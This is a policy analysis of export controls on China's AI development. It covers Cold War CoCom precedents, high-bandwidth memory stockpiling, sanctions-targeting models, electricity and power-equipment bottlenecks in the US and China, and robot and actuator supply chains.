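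The Soviet Union smuggled, spied and bought through third countries to get controlled technology. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, which compares CoCom with today's controls on China, recounts the best-known case. In 1987, American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers than before. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had broken CoCom's rules by selling the Soviets the advanced milling machinery used to make them.

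Estimates of what CoCom achieved are rough. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export-control effort, said the controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years, though he had an obvious interest in showing that they worked. Shortly afterwards the CIA reported that weak enforcement had let the Soviets apply integrated circuits to weapons faster than expected. Philip Hanson, in a study of how the Soviets acquired Western technology, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on their military development.

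Even this modest success is hard to credit to the controls alone. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its economy could not absorb and spread the technology it did obtain. Chinese firms are good at both. If that argument is right, an equally leaky embargo would achieve less against China than it did against the Soviet Union, because Chinese firms would make better use of each machine that got through.

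CoCom's lists also tended to grow. From the mid-1970s, American officials shifted their focus from finished products to the know-how for making them, and a 1976 Pentagon report favoured controlling ordinary commercial computers because they would prepare Soviet society to use advanced technology. Wider controls were harder to enforce and made the allies give up more trade. Washington responded to poor enforcement by applying its own rules to allied companies, which caused political crises within the alliance.

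### High-bandwidth memory, 2024

An AI processor can only work as fast as it receives data. High-bandwidth memory, made of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor, supplies that data. In 2024, Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States made almost all of this memory. China made hardly any, though Huawei's AI chips depended on it, so it looked like an excellent target. The control that the US government announced on 2 December 2024 covered all the high-bandwidth memory then in production, and exporters had until the end of the month to comply.

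Chinese companies had anticipated the memory control. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and others had been stockpiling Samsung's memory since early that year, and that China accounted for about 30 per cent of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had built up 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C chips. Each 910C contains two processor dies, so the stock was roughly enough for the three million dies that Huawei had obtained from TSMC through a proxy, and the control came too late to deny memory for them.

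The memory control may have limited what Huawei could make afterwards. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that CXMT, China's leading memory maker, would produce about two million memory stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. If those numbers are right, the control would have had little effect while the stock of memory lasted and a large effect once it ran out. But they are one firm's estimates, and the figure for CXMT is a forecast. Chinese factories also struggled to make enough good processors, so a shortage of finished AI chips would not by itself show that the memory control was responsible.

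Later US policy also worked against the control. Nvidia's H200 comes with six stacks of more advanced memory attached, so every H200 that Washington approves for China supplies that memory along with the processor.

### How time makes an input easier to replace

A country that loses a supplier can use its stocks immediately, but they run out. It can also ration quickly, by letting the price rise or by ordering factories to save the input for the most valuable uses. Britain bought nearly two-thirds of its calories abroad before the Second World War. According to VoxEU, food imports had fallen to half their early-war rate by 1942, yet calories per person stayed nearly constant because the British grew more and gave up foods they could do without. A poorer country that consumed fewer luxuries would have had less to give up.

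Finding new suppliers takes weeks or months if someone has the goods to sell and can deliver them, but years if someone must first build a factory. Redesign is usually slow as well. A glassmaker can't switch a furnace from gas to oil overnight, but Moll and colleagues document a German firm that did so with more time. The elasticity of substitution is higher over a year than over a week because more adjustments become possible, which economists call the Le Chatelier principle.

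In the table, a country with an elasticity of 0.05 loses 36 per cent of its output when it loses half of an input. If its stocks last until the elasticity has risen to 0.3, it loses 1.7 per cent. Stocks are therefore worth more than the production they directly support, because they carry the country through the period when it is least able to adapt. Stockpiles of memory gave Chinese firms more than a year to develop their own memory.

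The elasticity is also higher for an economy than for any one factory. An engineer may be right that a process needs a fixed amount of gas, but when gas becomes expensive, plants that use a lot of it shut down or shrink, and their customers import the product or buy something else. Moll and colleagues trace this point to the economist Hendrik Houthakker, who showed in 1955 that firms that each use inputs in fixed proportions can add up to an economy with an elasticity of one. The industry experts whom governments consult about essential inputs are therefore likely to overstate the effect of a shortage on the whole economy.

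Losing an input can harm a government that needs one particular industry even when the economy as a whole is barely affected. The loss of some chemical production had little effect on German GDP, but it would have hurt an army that depended on those chemicals. A chip shortage would likewise hurt a military laboratory that must run AI models on its own chips.

Some differences between chip controls and the wartime and energy cases suggest that chip denial would work better than those attempts did, and others suggest it would work worse. Germany already knew how to make bearings and needed only to rebuild plants, whereas China has to learn how to make the best chips. Gas from Texas burns much like gas from Siberia, and many countries sell it, but only a few companies make advanced chips or the tools for them. The failures of 1943 and 2022 therefore probably make chip denial look weaker than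 it is. But the war ended within two years of the Schweinfurt raids, while a peacetime control has to work for much longer as the target gets better at replacing what it was denied. Export controls also leave a country with everything it has already bought, whereas bombers destroyed German factories.

### Research on which exports to ban

Hausmann, Schetter and Yildirim (2022), in *On the Design of Effective Sanctions*, put several of these considerations into one formula. They wanted to know which of about 5,000 products the United States, the European Union and their partners should stop selling to Russia. In slightly simplified notation, the loss to the Russian economy is:

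loss ≈ *w*[*z* + (1 − *σ*)*z*²], where *z* = −ln(1 − *k*)/(*e* − 1)

Here *w* is spending on the product as a share of GDP, *k* is the coalition's share of supply, and *e* measures how easily buyers can switch to the same product from another country. As before, *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between this input and others. The loss is larger if the product is a big part of the economy, the coalition dominates supply, and buyers can't easily switch to other sellers or other inputs.

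The damage from a ban rises faster as the coalition's share of supply grows. If the country spends 1 per cent of GDP on a product, and *e* = 5 and *σ* = 0.2 as in the paper's illustration, a ban costs it about 0.20 per cent of GDP when the coalition supplies half the product, 0.65 per cent when it supplies 85 per cent, and 1.2 per cent when it supplies 95 per cent. Going from 85 to 95 per cent adds about seven times as much damage as going from 50 to 60. The last supplier to join can add more damage than all the earlier ones combined.

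Supplying most of a country's imports of a good does not make that good a strong target for sanctions if the country can easily switch suppliers. The coalition supplied 92 per cent of Russia's imports of machinery for germinating seeds and keeping bees, and 68 per cent of its imports of automatic control equipment. Russia spent slightly more on the farm machinery, but the control equipment ranks higher as a target because other countries' versions are much poorer substitutes. Hausmann and colleagues found that the sanctions of spring 2022 concentrated on large imports but otherwise had no systematic relation to their ranking. They estimated that better targeting and coordination would raise the cost to Russia by about 60 per cent at little or no extra cost to the coalition. In the published version (Hausmann, Schetter and Yildirim, 2024), the estimate is about 80 per cent.

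These results come from a model that assumes a ban stops every shipment from the coalition. They also depend on how lopsided the trade was. The European Union supplied about 40 per cent of Russia's imports, while Russia took less than 2 per cent of the EU's exports, which is why the estimated losses are typically a hundred times larger for Russia than for the countries imposing the bans. China is a far larger customer and supplier than Russia, so that ratio can't be assumed to apply to it.

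Robots, power equipment and laboratory instruments are capital goods, which last for years, so a ban stops only new purchases. If new purchases account for one-tenth of the services that a country gets from its machines, a ban has, in the short run, roughly one-tenth of the effect of a similar ban on a material that factories use up. Hausmann and colleagues noted that the sanctions on Russia fell heavily on capital goods and would therefore take time to hurt. AI chips are also capital goods, but a ban on new ones hurts sooner if a country wants many times its present stock.

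In *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) attribute a great power's influence to its ability to coordinate threats across separate economic relationships. A country that can withhold loans, parts and technology together can demand more than one that controls a single input. The target gives in only if complying would hurt it less than the punishment. Their 2025 paper, *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, applies this reasoning to the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines. Threatening to withhold them is powerful only as long as China cannot buy or build a close substitute.

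Unlike coercion, denial needs no demand, because its aim is to deprive the rival. But the target's losses are calculated the same way in both cases, and the same warning about market share applies. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) argues that controlling 95 per cent of an input gives a power far more leverage than controlling 85 per cent, since at 85 per cent the target has a workable alternative. The paper's main example is finance. After 2014, Russia built up its own payment system and links to Chinese ones, which helped blunt the sanctions of 2022.

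Threats and controls also encourage such alternatives. Clayton and colleagues used language models to read analysts' reports and earnings calls, and found that Chinese firms responded to the American semiconductor controls by spending more on research at home. What firms tell investors is weak evidence of what the research achieved, but it does show that the controls gave them a reason to invest in substitutes. A government that restricts an input too early, or many inputs at once, may lead its rival to develop alternatives before denial would have been most useful.

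### Five conditions for a good target

The cases and the research suggest five conditions that an input should meet before a government restricts it:

1. The input is scarce in the rival's economy. Germany had more ball bearings than it needed for essential uses. In the terms of the previous section, the input should have a high output elasticity in the rival's economy, whatever it has at home.
2. The rival would find it hard to replace, even after using its stocks and changing its designs. The right period to judge this over is the time for which the policy has to work, which may be several years.
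3. The restricting coalition supplies most of it. Russia supplied just over half of Germany's gas, and that was too little.
4. The coalition can enforce the restriction. CoCom's members controlled the best machine tools and still could not keep them all from Soviet shipyards.
5. The cost to the coalition, including retaliation, is lower than the gain.

The conditions depend on one another, so a high score on market share can't make up for poor enforcement. Suppose that the coalition supplies 90 per cent of an input and stops 80 per cent of its own shipments. The rival then loses 72 per cent of its supply. If smuggling grows until the coalition stops only half, the rival loses 45 per cent. At an elasticity of 0.1, the table suggests that the rival would lose most of its output in the first case and a modest part of it in the second.

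Announcing a control in advance also weakens it, because the rival can buy several years' supply before it takes effect, as Huawei seems to have done with memory chips. The coalition's own companies will gladly sell it. This problem is worst for goods that are small, valuable and durable, such as memory chips, which are much easier to store than electricity, which nobody can stockpile for a year.

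### AI chips as the benchmark

Chips meet the scarcity condition well. Companies asked Washington to approve 3.4 million H200-class chips for China in six months, which suggests that Chinese buyers wanted many more than they had. Whether chips would still be the scarce input after a large increase in their supply depends on how much power and how many robots and laboratories China has.

AI chips are also hard to replace, though less so each year. Heim's three-to-one comparison between Huawei's chips and Nvidia's shows that China has a substitute, but a poor one, and better algorithms let it do more with the chips it has.

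The coalition's control over chip design and chipmaking equipment is unusually strong, but weaker than its market share suggests. Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export Controls?*, calls the agreement with Japan and the Netherlands on chipmaking tools a political success but notes that neither country matched every American rule. For example, neither barred its citizens from working in advanced Chinese chip factories. Because damage rises steeply near full control, small gaps like this matter more than they would for an ordinary product.

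Enforcement is the clearest weakness. The Institute for Progress forecasts that rented and smuggled chips will together provide about 40 per cent of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. If the November 2026 rule on foreign data centres closes the rental gap, which is the larger of the two, chips will come much closer to meeting the fourth condition. The rule could plausibly do this, because data centres are large and easier to find than smuggled processors.

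The drawbacks are harder to judge. American chipmakers lose sales, and China has shown with its curbs on metals that it can retaliate. But in the previous section's example, an extra unit of AI work was worth about fifty times as much in the rival's economy as in the leader's, which counts in favor of controls. A government mainly concerned about China's military AI may accept large commercial losses to delay it by a few years. One that hopes to hold back China's whole economy should ask for much stronger evidence, because whole economies have proved very good at finding substitutes.

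## Electricity: market data and power equipment as a target

Chip controls are much less effective if China would run out of electricity before it could use more chips. In the United States, the worry is that companies will have chips but nowhere to power them. Companies' behaviour gives some evidence on both questions, which national totals can't settle. When power is scarce, chips sit in warehouses, developers queue for years to join the grid, and buyers pay far more than usual for immediately available electricity. When chips are scarce, powered buildings stand partly empty and companies try to buy more chips than they can get.

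### The American queue

AI data centres worldwide could draw about 30 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview for the research institute Epoch AI (Ostrovsky, 2026). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Most of this demand is in the United States, which had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters as of May 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Anthropic, an AI company that would gain from faster permits, expects the American AI industry to need at least 50 GW by 2028. If the present trend lasts until 2030, AI demand could reach 100 GW (Ostrovsky, 2026). American industry as a whole used an average of 120 GW in 2025.

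Before a grid operator connects a power plant or a data centre, it simulates power flows at peak demand to find which lines and substations need upgrading. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) reports that the median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. It argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but lacks a quick way to deliver it.

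In July 2026, large users in Texas were asking the state's grid operator, ERCOT, for 474 GW, about 90 per cent of it for data centres, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). Texas had never used more than 91 GW at one time. Data centres' requests had roughly tripled since October 2025.

The total greatly overstates real demand. Developers have paid little for a place in the queue, so many apply before they have customers or land, or apply for the same project in several places. In mid-2024, developers did not control a site for 68 per cent of the capacity in one Ohio utility's queue. The chairman of the Texas utility commission expects that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*).

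But the wait is real. Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, found that Texas had approved barely more than one gigawatt in the previous twelve months. Many developers have therefore ordered gas generators to run on site. The three main types cost about the same, and as of December 2025 all had long waits:

| On-site generator | Cost per kilowatt | Wait for a new unit |
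|---|---|---|
| Turbine adapted from a jet engine | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months |
| Industrial gas turbine | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months |
| Piston engine | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months |

Grid equipment is slow to arrive too. Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* reports that the wait for a large transformer has grown from months to years.

The price developers will pay to avoid waiting is better evidence than the length of the queue. Pandey and colleagues estimate that an AI cloud brings in $10 billion to $12 billion of revenue a year per gigawatt. At that rate, opening a 400-megawatt data centre six months early brings in an extra $2.0 billion to $2.4 billion. Its turbines would cost at most $800 million, excluding fuel and spare units. The extra revenue is not all profit, but it explains why developers accept power that is often much more expensive than the grid's.

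### Whether power is the binding constraint

The heads of the largest AI companies say that electricity limits them. Works in Progress quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang predicting that every future data centre will be "power-limited" and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg saying that his company would build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. Quartz's *Experts warn U.S. grid limits could hand AI advantage to China* calls power the biggest bottleneck in the American buildout. These executives know their business, but they also want governments to approve power plants faster, and Huang would prefer that attention go to a power shortage rather than to a shortage of Nvidia's chips.

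Epoch AI disagrees, arguing in a December 2025 article that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The main reason, according to Ostrovsky, is that energy costs little compared with hardware, so companies that can afford the chips can probably afford the power. Epoch's figures support this. Chips take about 40 per cent of the power in an AI data centre, so a one-gigawatt site could hold 400,000 of Nvidia's B200s, which would cost about $14 billion at Epoch's estimated price. Gas turbines for the whole site would cost $1.5 billion to $2 billion, or 11 to 14 per cent of the cost of the chips. Levitt and Giuffre, writing for the data company S&P Global, also think demand can still be met, even though they expect it to outgrow the grid, because developers will pay a premium for power that arrives quickly.

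Both sides may be right, since one company can pay to get around a shortage that the industry as a whole can't yet escape. Elon Musk's xAI got its Memphis data centre running within months by renting truck-mounted turbines, but other developers could then no longer rent those turbines. In Germany in 2022, by contrast, the economy as a whole adapted more easily than any single factory.

How soon the industry can get around this bottleneck depends on how fast manufacturers expand. Pandey and colleagues count twelve suppliers with American data-centre orders of more than 400 megawatts each, including Wärtsilä, a Finnish maker of ship engines, and a company that was developing a supersonic airliner. New suppliers eventually shorten the wait, but at the end of 2025 it was still getting longer for every type of generator.

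So far, power has slowed the American buildout without stopping it. The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 0.3 GW running in April 2026, and Kern reports that Oracle had delivered buildings with twice that capacity by September. But this growth may overstate how well the grid can meet new demand, because sites that opened in 2024 and 2025 had secured their power in 2022 and 2023, before the rush. Data centres due in 2027 will be a harder test.

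In the production model, American power is a complement to chips with a low elasticity in any given month, because chips can't run on anything else. Over two or three years, companies can get more power for roughly a tenth of what they spend on hardware. Power is therefore a serious bottleneck for a company trying to open a data centre next spring, but it gives little reason to expect American chips to sit idle for long.

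### China has the power and lacks the chips

China connected 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States did, according to an analyst cited by Delaware Valley Journal. Wind and solar made up 83 per cent of it, and they produce far less over a year than they would at their rated capacity. But coal and gas alone added 54 GW, more than the United States added from all sources.

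AI needs only a small part of this. Heim put China's share of world compute at 12 per cent in 2025, while AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* assumes 15 per cent for 2026 in a scenario about the AI race. If the share is 15 per cent and Chinese chips use twice as much electricity per calculation as everyone else's, China's AI data centres would account for about 8 of the world's 30 GW. Ten times as much AI, on equally inefficient chips, would need about 80 GW, which China would add in a year and a half if it kept building coal and gas plants at the 2024 rate. Other users also want that electricity, but a government that prioritises AI could supply data centres first.

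Reports from the ground agree, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. Fortune (2025) and Quartz both report that the Chinese industry regards energy as a "solved problem", and both take the phrase from one analyst, Rui Ma, who had just toured the country's AI centres.

The H200 applications are stronger evidence. Companies applied to ship 3.4 million of the chips. At 700 watts each, and with chips using 40 per cent of a site's power, they would fill data centres drawing about 6 GW. Buyers who expect to get only part of an order may ask for more than they need, as American developers do in Texas. But they would have little reason to ask for so many if they could not power even the 879,000 that Washington approved.

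China's chip supply looks quite different. Blablová and Rahman (2025) report in another Epoch analysis, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, that Huawei made about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China. Huawei's target for 2025 was 400,000 chips, including both the 910B and the newer 910C. Fewer than half the chips made by SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer, reportedly work, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC on a similar process.

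Huawei's software is also newer than Nvidia's and crashes often. That helps explain why Chinese developers such as ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips mainly for running models and save their Nvidia chips for training. Blablová and Rahman concluded that China would stay at least one hardware generation behind, and at a substantial disadvantage for the rest of the decade, unless export controls weakened or China solved several manufacturing problems in record time.

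They wrote in July 2025, before Washington loosened the H200 rules. Estimates of how much computing power China can add in 2026 vary enormously with the source of the chips. SemiAnalysis forecasts enough Chinese memory output for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs a year once Huawei has used up its stockpile. If all the approved H200s had arrived, they would have matched the rated speed of about 1.2 million more 910Cs. No plausible change in China's electricity supply would have mattered as much in 2026 as that licensing decision.

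### How far electricity can replace better chips

A country with cheap power can run less efficient chips and pay the larger electricity bill. According to Blablová and Rahman's appendix, a B200 performs 2,250 trillion calculations a second and draws 1,000 watts, or 2.25 trillion calculations per joule, while Huawei's 910C performs 752 trillion a second at 700 watts, or 1.07 trillion per joule. The Chinese chip therefore needs about 2.1 times as much electricity for the same number of calculations.

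To match 100,000 B200s takes about 300,000 910Cs, as Heim estimated. If chips take 40 per cent of a site's power in both countries, this is how the two compare:

| | 100,000 B200s | About 300,000 910Cs |
|---|---|---|
| Power drawn by the chips | 100 MW | 209 MW |
| Power drawn by the whole site | 250 MW | about 525 MW |
| Cost of the chips at Epoch's estimated prices | $3.5 billion | $7.8 billion |

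The Chinese site draws an extra 275 megawatts, which would cost about $190 million a year at an assumed price of eight cents per kilowatt-hour. Generating that much power takes about half of one per cent of the coal and gas capacity that China added in 2024. Cheap electricity makes up for the inefficiency, but the extra spending on chips is far larger, equal to the cost of more than twenty years of the extra electricity.

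The 300,000 chips, however, equal three-quarters of the total Huawei hoped to make in 2025, and building more power stations won't increase chip production.

The power ratio varies with the workload. When a model answers users, the chip's speed often depends on how fast it can read its memory. By that measure, 2.5 of the 910Cs match one B200 and use 1.75 times the power. But linking three times as many chips takes more network equipment, which raises the ratio.

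The energy penalty will also grow if Chinese chips stop improving. The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has risen by 40 per cent a year, according to Epoch AI, so a factor of 2.1 equals a little over two years of progress. If Huawei were stuck with the 910C for two more years while that trend continued, the factor would be about four. China could still find the electricity, but it would need four times as much to run each AI worker, and it could not build enough chips to run many more of them.

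### Turbines, transformers, inverters and reactors as targets

Power equipment is therefore a poor target for export controls, even before considering who sells it. The most important of the five conditions drawn from past embargoes is that the input be scarce in the rival's economy, and electricity isn't scarce in China. AI also uses so little of it that a partial shortage would fall on other users. China would give up its least valuable uses of power first, as Mancur Olson argued in the case of ball bearings. A coalition would have to do very serious damage to the whole national grid to leave Chinese AI short of electricity.

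Gas turbines come closest to meeting the condition on supply. GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Power of Japan dominate the market, so three friendly governments could stop most sales. Turbines are also easier to track than chips because they are large and few in number and need regular servicing. But China can generate the same electricity from coal, wind and sunlight with equipment it makes itself.

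China could also retaliate easily. The hardest turbine parts to obtain are the blades and cores, whose makers use yttrium, a metal that China already puts under export control. If China cut off yttrium in response to a turbine ban, American data centres would wait even longer for their generators, while China would lose a fuel option it hardly needs. The United States might have a better reason to restrict turbine exports if factories were filling Chinese orders ahead of American ones, but the restriction would then serve to ration a scarce product at home.

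Transformers, which raise or lower voltage between the power lines and the user, are also a poor target for export controls because China can supply its own. Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy and several South Korean companies make large ones, but so do Chinese manufacturers such as TBEA, which equip China's grid and also export. The United States is the country facing long waits for transformers, so it would hurt itself by starting a trade war over them.

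Inverters turn the direct current from solar panels and batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. China has the leverage over their supply because the world's two largest makers, Huawei and Sungrow, are Chinese, and the best-known Western rival, SMA of Germany, is much smaller.

Reuters reported in June 2025 that the US Commerce Department had suspended licences for American suppliers to sell parts and equipment to Chinese nuclear plants. Both governments were withholding goods the other wanted in a trade dispute at the time, so the suspension looks more like bargaining than an attempt to limit the electricity available to Chinese AI. It would have done little to limit that electricity, because nuclear plants supply about 5 per cent of China's power and China builds reactors to its own designs. Reactors also take five years or more to finish, so a ban that stopped a new one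 today would not reduce supply until after 2030.

Power equipment also lasts for decades, so China would have more time to replace the missing parts than it had for high-bandwidth memory.

### The 2026 ban on new foreign inverters

The main American action on power equipment in 2026 was an import ban. On 28 July, the Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made inverters with remote connections, along with mobile robots, to its list of security risks. Most electronic devices that communicate need the commission's authorisation before they can be sold in the United States. The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026) explains that new models of the listed equipment generally can't get the authorisation they need for import or sale. Importers can keep selling models that are already authorised, and owners can keep using the inverters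 they have.

The ban does not single out any country, although much of the coverage described it as a measure against China. Mondaq's *The FCC Reaches Deeper Into The Grid* (2026) notes that the ban covers connected inverters made abroad, whatever the producer's nationality. It applies to a new German model and to an American company's model made in Mexico. Manufacturers can apply until January 2028 for conditional approval from the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security.

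The security argument is plausible. If a maker can update an inverter over the internet, an attacker could switch it off, and switching off enough inverters at once could destabilise a grid. Security researchers found 46 flaws in products from Sungrow, SMA and the Chinese company Growatt and described how an attacker might exploit them, but they did not observe such an attack.

The government also hopes to protect the AI buildout and bring manufacturing home, according to The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* (2026). These aims conflict in the short run. National Law Review's *FCC Widens Tech Crackdown to Humanoid Robots and Power Inverters* (2026) lists AI data centres, battery storage and microgrids among the uses of inverters. Battery and solar projects are some of the quicker ways to add power, and the ban gives their developers fewer inverters to choose from.

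For now the ban worsens the American power bottleneck only slightly, because the authorised inverter models remain on sale and gas turbines don't need inverters to supply the grid. The effect will grow as those models go out of date. If American factories can't replace them by about 2028, officials will have to approve many exceptions or accept fewer and more expensive batteries. The ban doesn't reduce China's supply of inverters, and it may make them slightly cheaper for Chinese buyers.

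### The pause in Texas

Data centre developers can't always pay to connect to the grid sooner, as Texas showed in 2026. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to audit every data centre waiting to connect and to approve no more connections until the audit was finished. ERCOT postponed its first group study of large projects, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). The order probably did not apply to sites that generate all their own power, or to the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's grid, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

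On 21 September, Abbott narrowed that gap by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing data-centre projects the permits that on-site gas plants need for their emissions. The agency resumed normal reviews in November, after Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned on keeping data-centre approvals on hold until legislators passed new laws (La Nación, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*). The first permit after the freeze apparently went to a $24 billion SpaceX project.

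At the start of December, regulators planned to finish the audit by the 10th and discuss it on the 17th, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Hinojosa takes office on 19 January and has promised a moratorium. New York began a year-long halt in July, so a developer can't assume that another state will be less restrictive.

The pause worsened the bottleneck in 2026, and a moratorium would worsen it further. The pause also pushes developers towards on-site gas, where they compete for scarce turbines. But the audit could help if it removes projects that nobody intends to build, because serious projects would then have fewer ahead of them in the queue.

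Senate Bill 6, a Texas law from 2025, should help more reliably. It requires large users to prove that they control a site, disclose duplicate connection requests, contribute to the cost of their connection and accept supply cuts during an emergency. These rules discourage developers from filing speculative requests and give residents less reason to fear that they will pay for nearby data centres. That fear has some basis in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern grid, where wholesale electricity prices rose 76 per cent in the year to early 2026 and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres.

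### Federal efforts to connect more power

Federal policy has concentrated on the queue of power plants waiting to connect to the grid. A 2023 order from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission pushed grid operators to study projects in groups, so that they have to redo fewer studies when one project withdraws. Pandey and colleagues note that the reforms were not fully in place until 2025. Works in Progress considers them necessary but reports that the backlog has kept growing because projects still join a first-come, first-served queue.

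It proposes that grid operators auction places in a faster queue. A developer with customers waiting would outbid one with a speculative plan. The bids would also show how much an earlier connection is worth, which the current queue does not reveal. Several regional operators have created fast tracks, but they choose projects by an official score instead of a price.

These changes ease the American bottleneck only slowly, because new plants and lines take years to build after the studies end. Data centres could provide a quicker gain. Grids have to be large enough for a few hours of extreme demand each year, so they have spare capacity the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that data centres could use 76 GW of this capacity if they partly shut down at those peaks, giving up only 0.25 per cent of their yearly consumption. That would cover most of the demand that Epoch's trend implies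 for 2030. But it is hard to get operators to switch off chips that earn billions of dollars a year, and a shutdown could ruin a training run that is under way.

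## Robots: market data and the record of restrictions

China has enough electricity for many more chips, and it seems well supplied with factory robots too, since it installs more of them than the rest of the world combined. These are mostly mechanical arms fixed to the floor, and carmakers have used them for decades. Humanoid robots, which usually walk on two legs, are a very different market. They are new, and hardly any of them do paid work.

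### Factory robots and humanoids

Robbins (2026), who heads a trade association for robot and drone makers, told a House subcommittee in April that China installed 276,288 factory robots in 2023 and the United States 37,587. American demand has barely changed since. TecnoAndroid's *Robot industriali, Trump li dichiara minaccia alla sicurezza USA* (2026) cites an International Federation of Robotics count of nearly 38,500 for 2025, which makes the United States the second-largest market. Factories worldwide installed about 500,000 robots a year between 2020 and 2024. CyberScoop puts China's share at 54 per cent and America's at 9, but the American share is probably closer to 8 per cent, since 9 per cent would mean 45,000 robots a year, more than either US count above.

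The United States has six to ten times as much compute as China, according to Lennart Heim's figures. China installs about seven times as many factory robots as the United States, or roughly 45 to 75 times as many per unit of compute. China therefore resembles the rival in the production example that has plenty of robots and too few chips.

But most of these robots can't do much of what an AI worker would need. Cheung (2025), a China specialist at the Jamestown Foundation, told a congressional commission that 55 per cent of China's factory robots move materials and 25 per cent weld, with fairly low precision. A welding arm repeats a set path, so better planning can improve its work only to a limited extent. The *RFI Response* from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) distinguishes between robots that pick things up and put them down and robots that can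 insert, thread and adjust by touch. AI workers would need the second kind for much assembly and repair work, and no country has many good ones.

Makers shipped about 15,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia cited in CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products*. Two Chinese companies, Unitree and AgiBot, each shipped more than 5,000, while Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred at most. Estimates of China's share that year range from about 85 to 90 per cent. Its share was 97 per cent in the first three quarters of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026).

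Those are shares of sales, and most buyers don't use the robots for production. Unitree has sold thousands to university researchers and other robot makers, The Straits Times reports, and no country yet uses humanoids at scale in its factories. China's economic planning agency has warned of a bubble. The shipment counts are also uncertain. In its filing to a federal investigation that opened in September 2025, CSET still put total humanoid shipments in the hundreds. It also notes that the electronics manufacturer Foxconn promised in 2011 to deploy a million robots within three years but had deployed 40,000 by 2016.

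China's lead in humanoids therefore gives it cheap designs and manufacturing experience, but adds almost nothing to its output today. A government that denied China humanoids would be acting on an uncertain forecast of what the robots will be able to do in several years.

### Who makes the parts

Robots move using actuators, which typically combine a motor, gears, a position sensor and control electronics. A factory arm has six or seven, and a humanoid has 20 to 30 or more. Actuators account for 40 to 60 per cent of a humanoid's hardware cost, according to an estimate by the research firm Gavekal in KrASIA.

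An electric motor spins fast but with little force, so most joints need a reducer, a set of gears that trades speed for force. Precise joints often use a harmonic reducer, in which an oval plug turns within a thin, flexible toothed ring and presses its teeth against those of a rigid outer ring. The flexible ring has slightly fewer teeth than the outer ring, so it shifts only a little with each turn of the motor. This makes the joint small and light, with almost no play. Tesla's Optimus humanoid has 14 of these reducers. For limbs that need a straight push, designers can use a planetary roller screw, which turns rotation into linear motion and withstands heavy loads.

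The table combines information from Cheung, CSET and KrASIA, with the magnet share from The Robot Report.

| Part | Leading suppliers | China's own supply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic reducers | Harmonic Drive Systems of Japan, about 80% of the world market | One firm, Green Harmonic, has about 26% of the Chinese market |
| Planetary roller screws | Japanese and European firms, about 90% of the Chinese market in 2022 | Behind in precision machining |
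| Precision motors | Maxon (Switzerland), Faulhaber (Germany), Kollmorgen and Moog (United States) | Gaining in less demanding robots |
| Magnets for motors | China, over 90% of world production | Dominant |
| Six-axis force sensors | ATI (United States) | Less sensitive and easier to overload |
| Lidar and batteries | China, most of the supply for robots | Dominant |
| Computing | Mainly foreign AI chips; NXP (Netherlands) for microcontrollers | Huawei and others, short of advanced chips |

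Most of these shares date from 2022 to early 2025, and Chinese suppliers have had time to improve since then. CSET also gives the 80 per cent figure for harmonic reducers, but takes it from Cheung, so the two sources are not independent.

Software is harder to assign to a country. Huawei has opened a centre in Shenzhen to develop robot software and hardware with companies such as Leju Robotics. In June 2026 Nvidia published a humanoid design built on a Unitree body, which mixes American and Chinese technology. Developers everywhere also lack the recordings of robots doing real work that they need to train their models.

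### Proposals to deny China parts

Cheung proposed targeted export controls on AI chips, robotic actuators and navigation sensors, and on robot control systems and AI software with military uses. He wanted the US government to add Chinese companies that develop autonomous weapons to the Entity List before they became a problem, and to coordinate with Japan, South Korea and the European Union. He also called for a committee to map the supply chain. The mapping should come first, because CSET found so little reliable data on robot parts that it called estimating American demand "nearly impossible".

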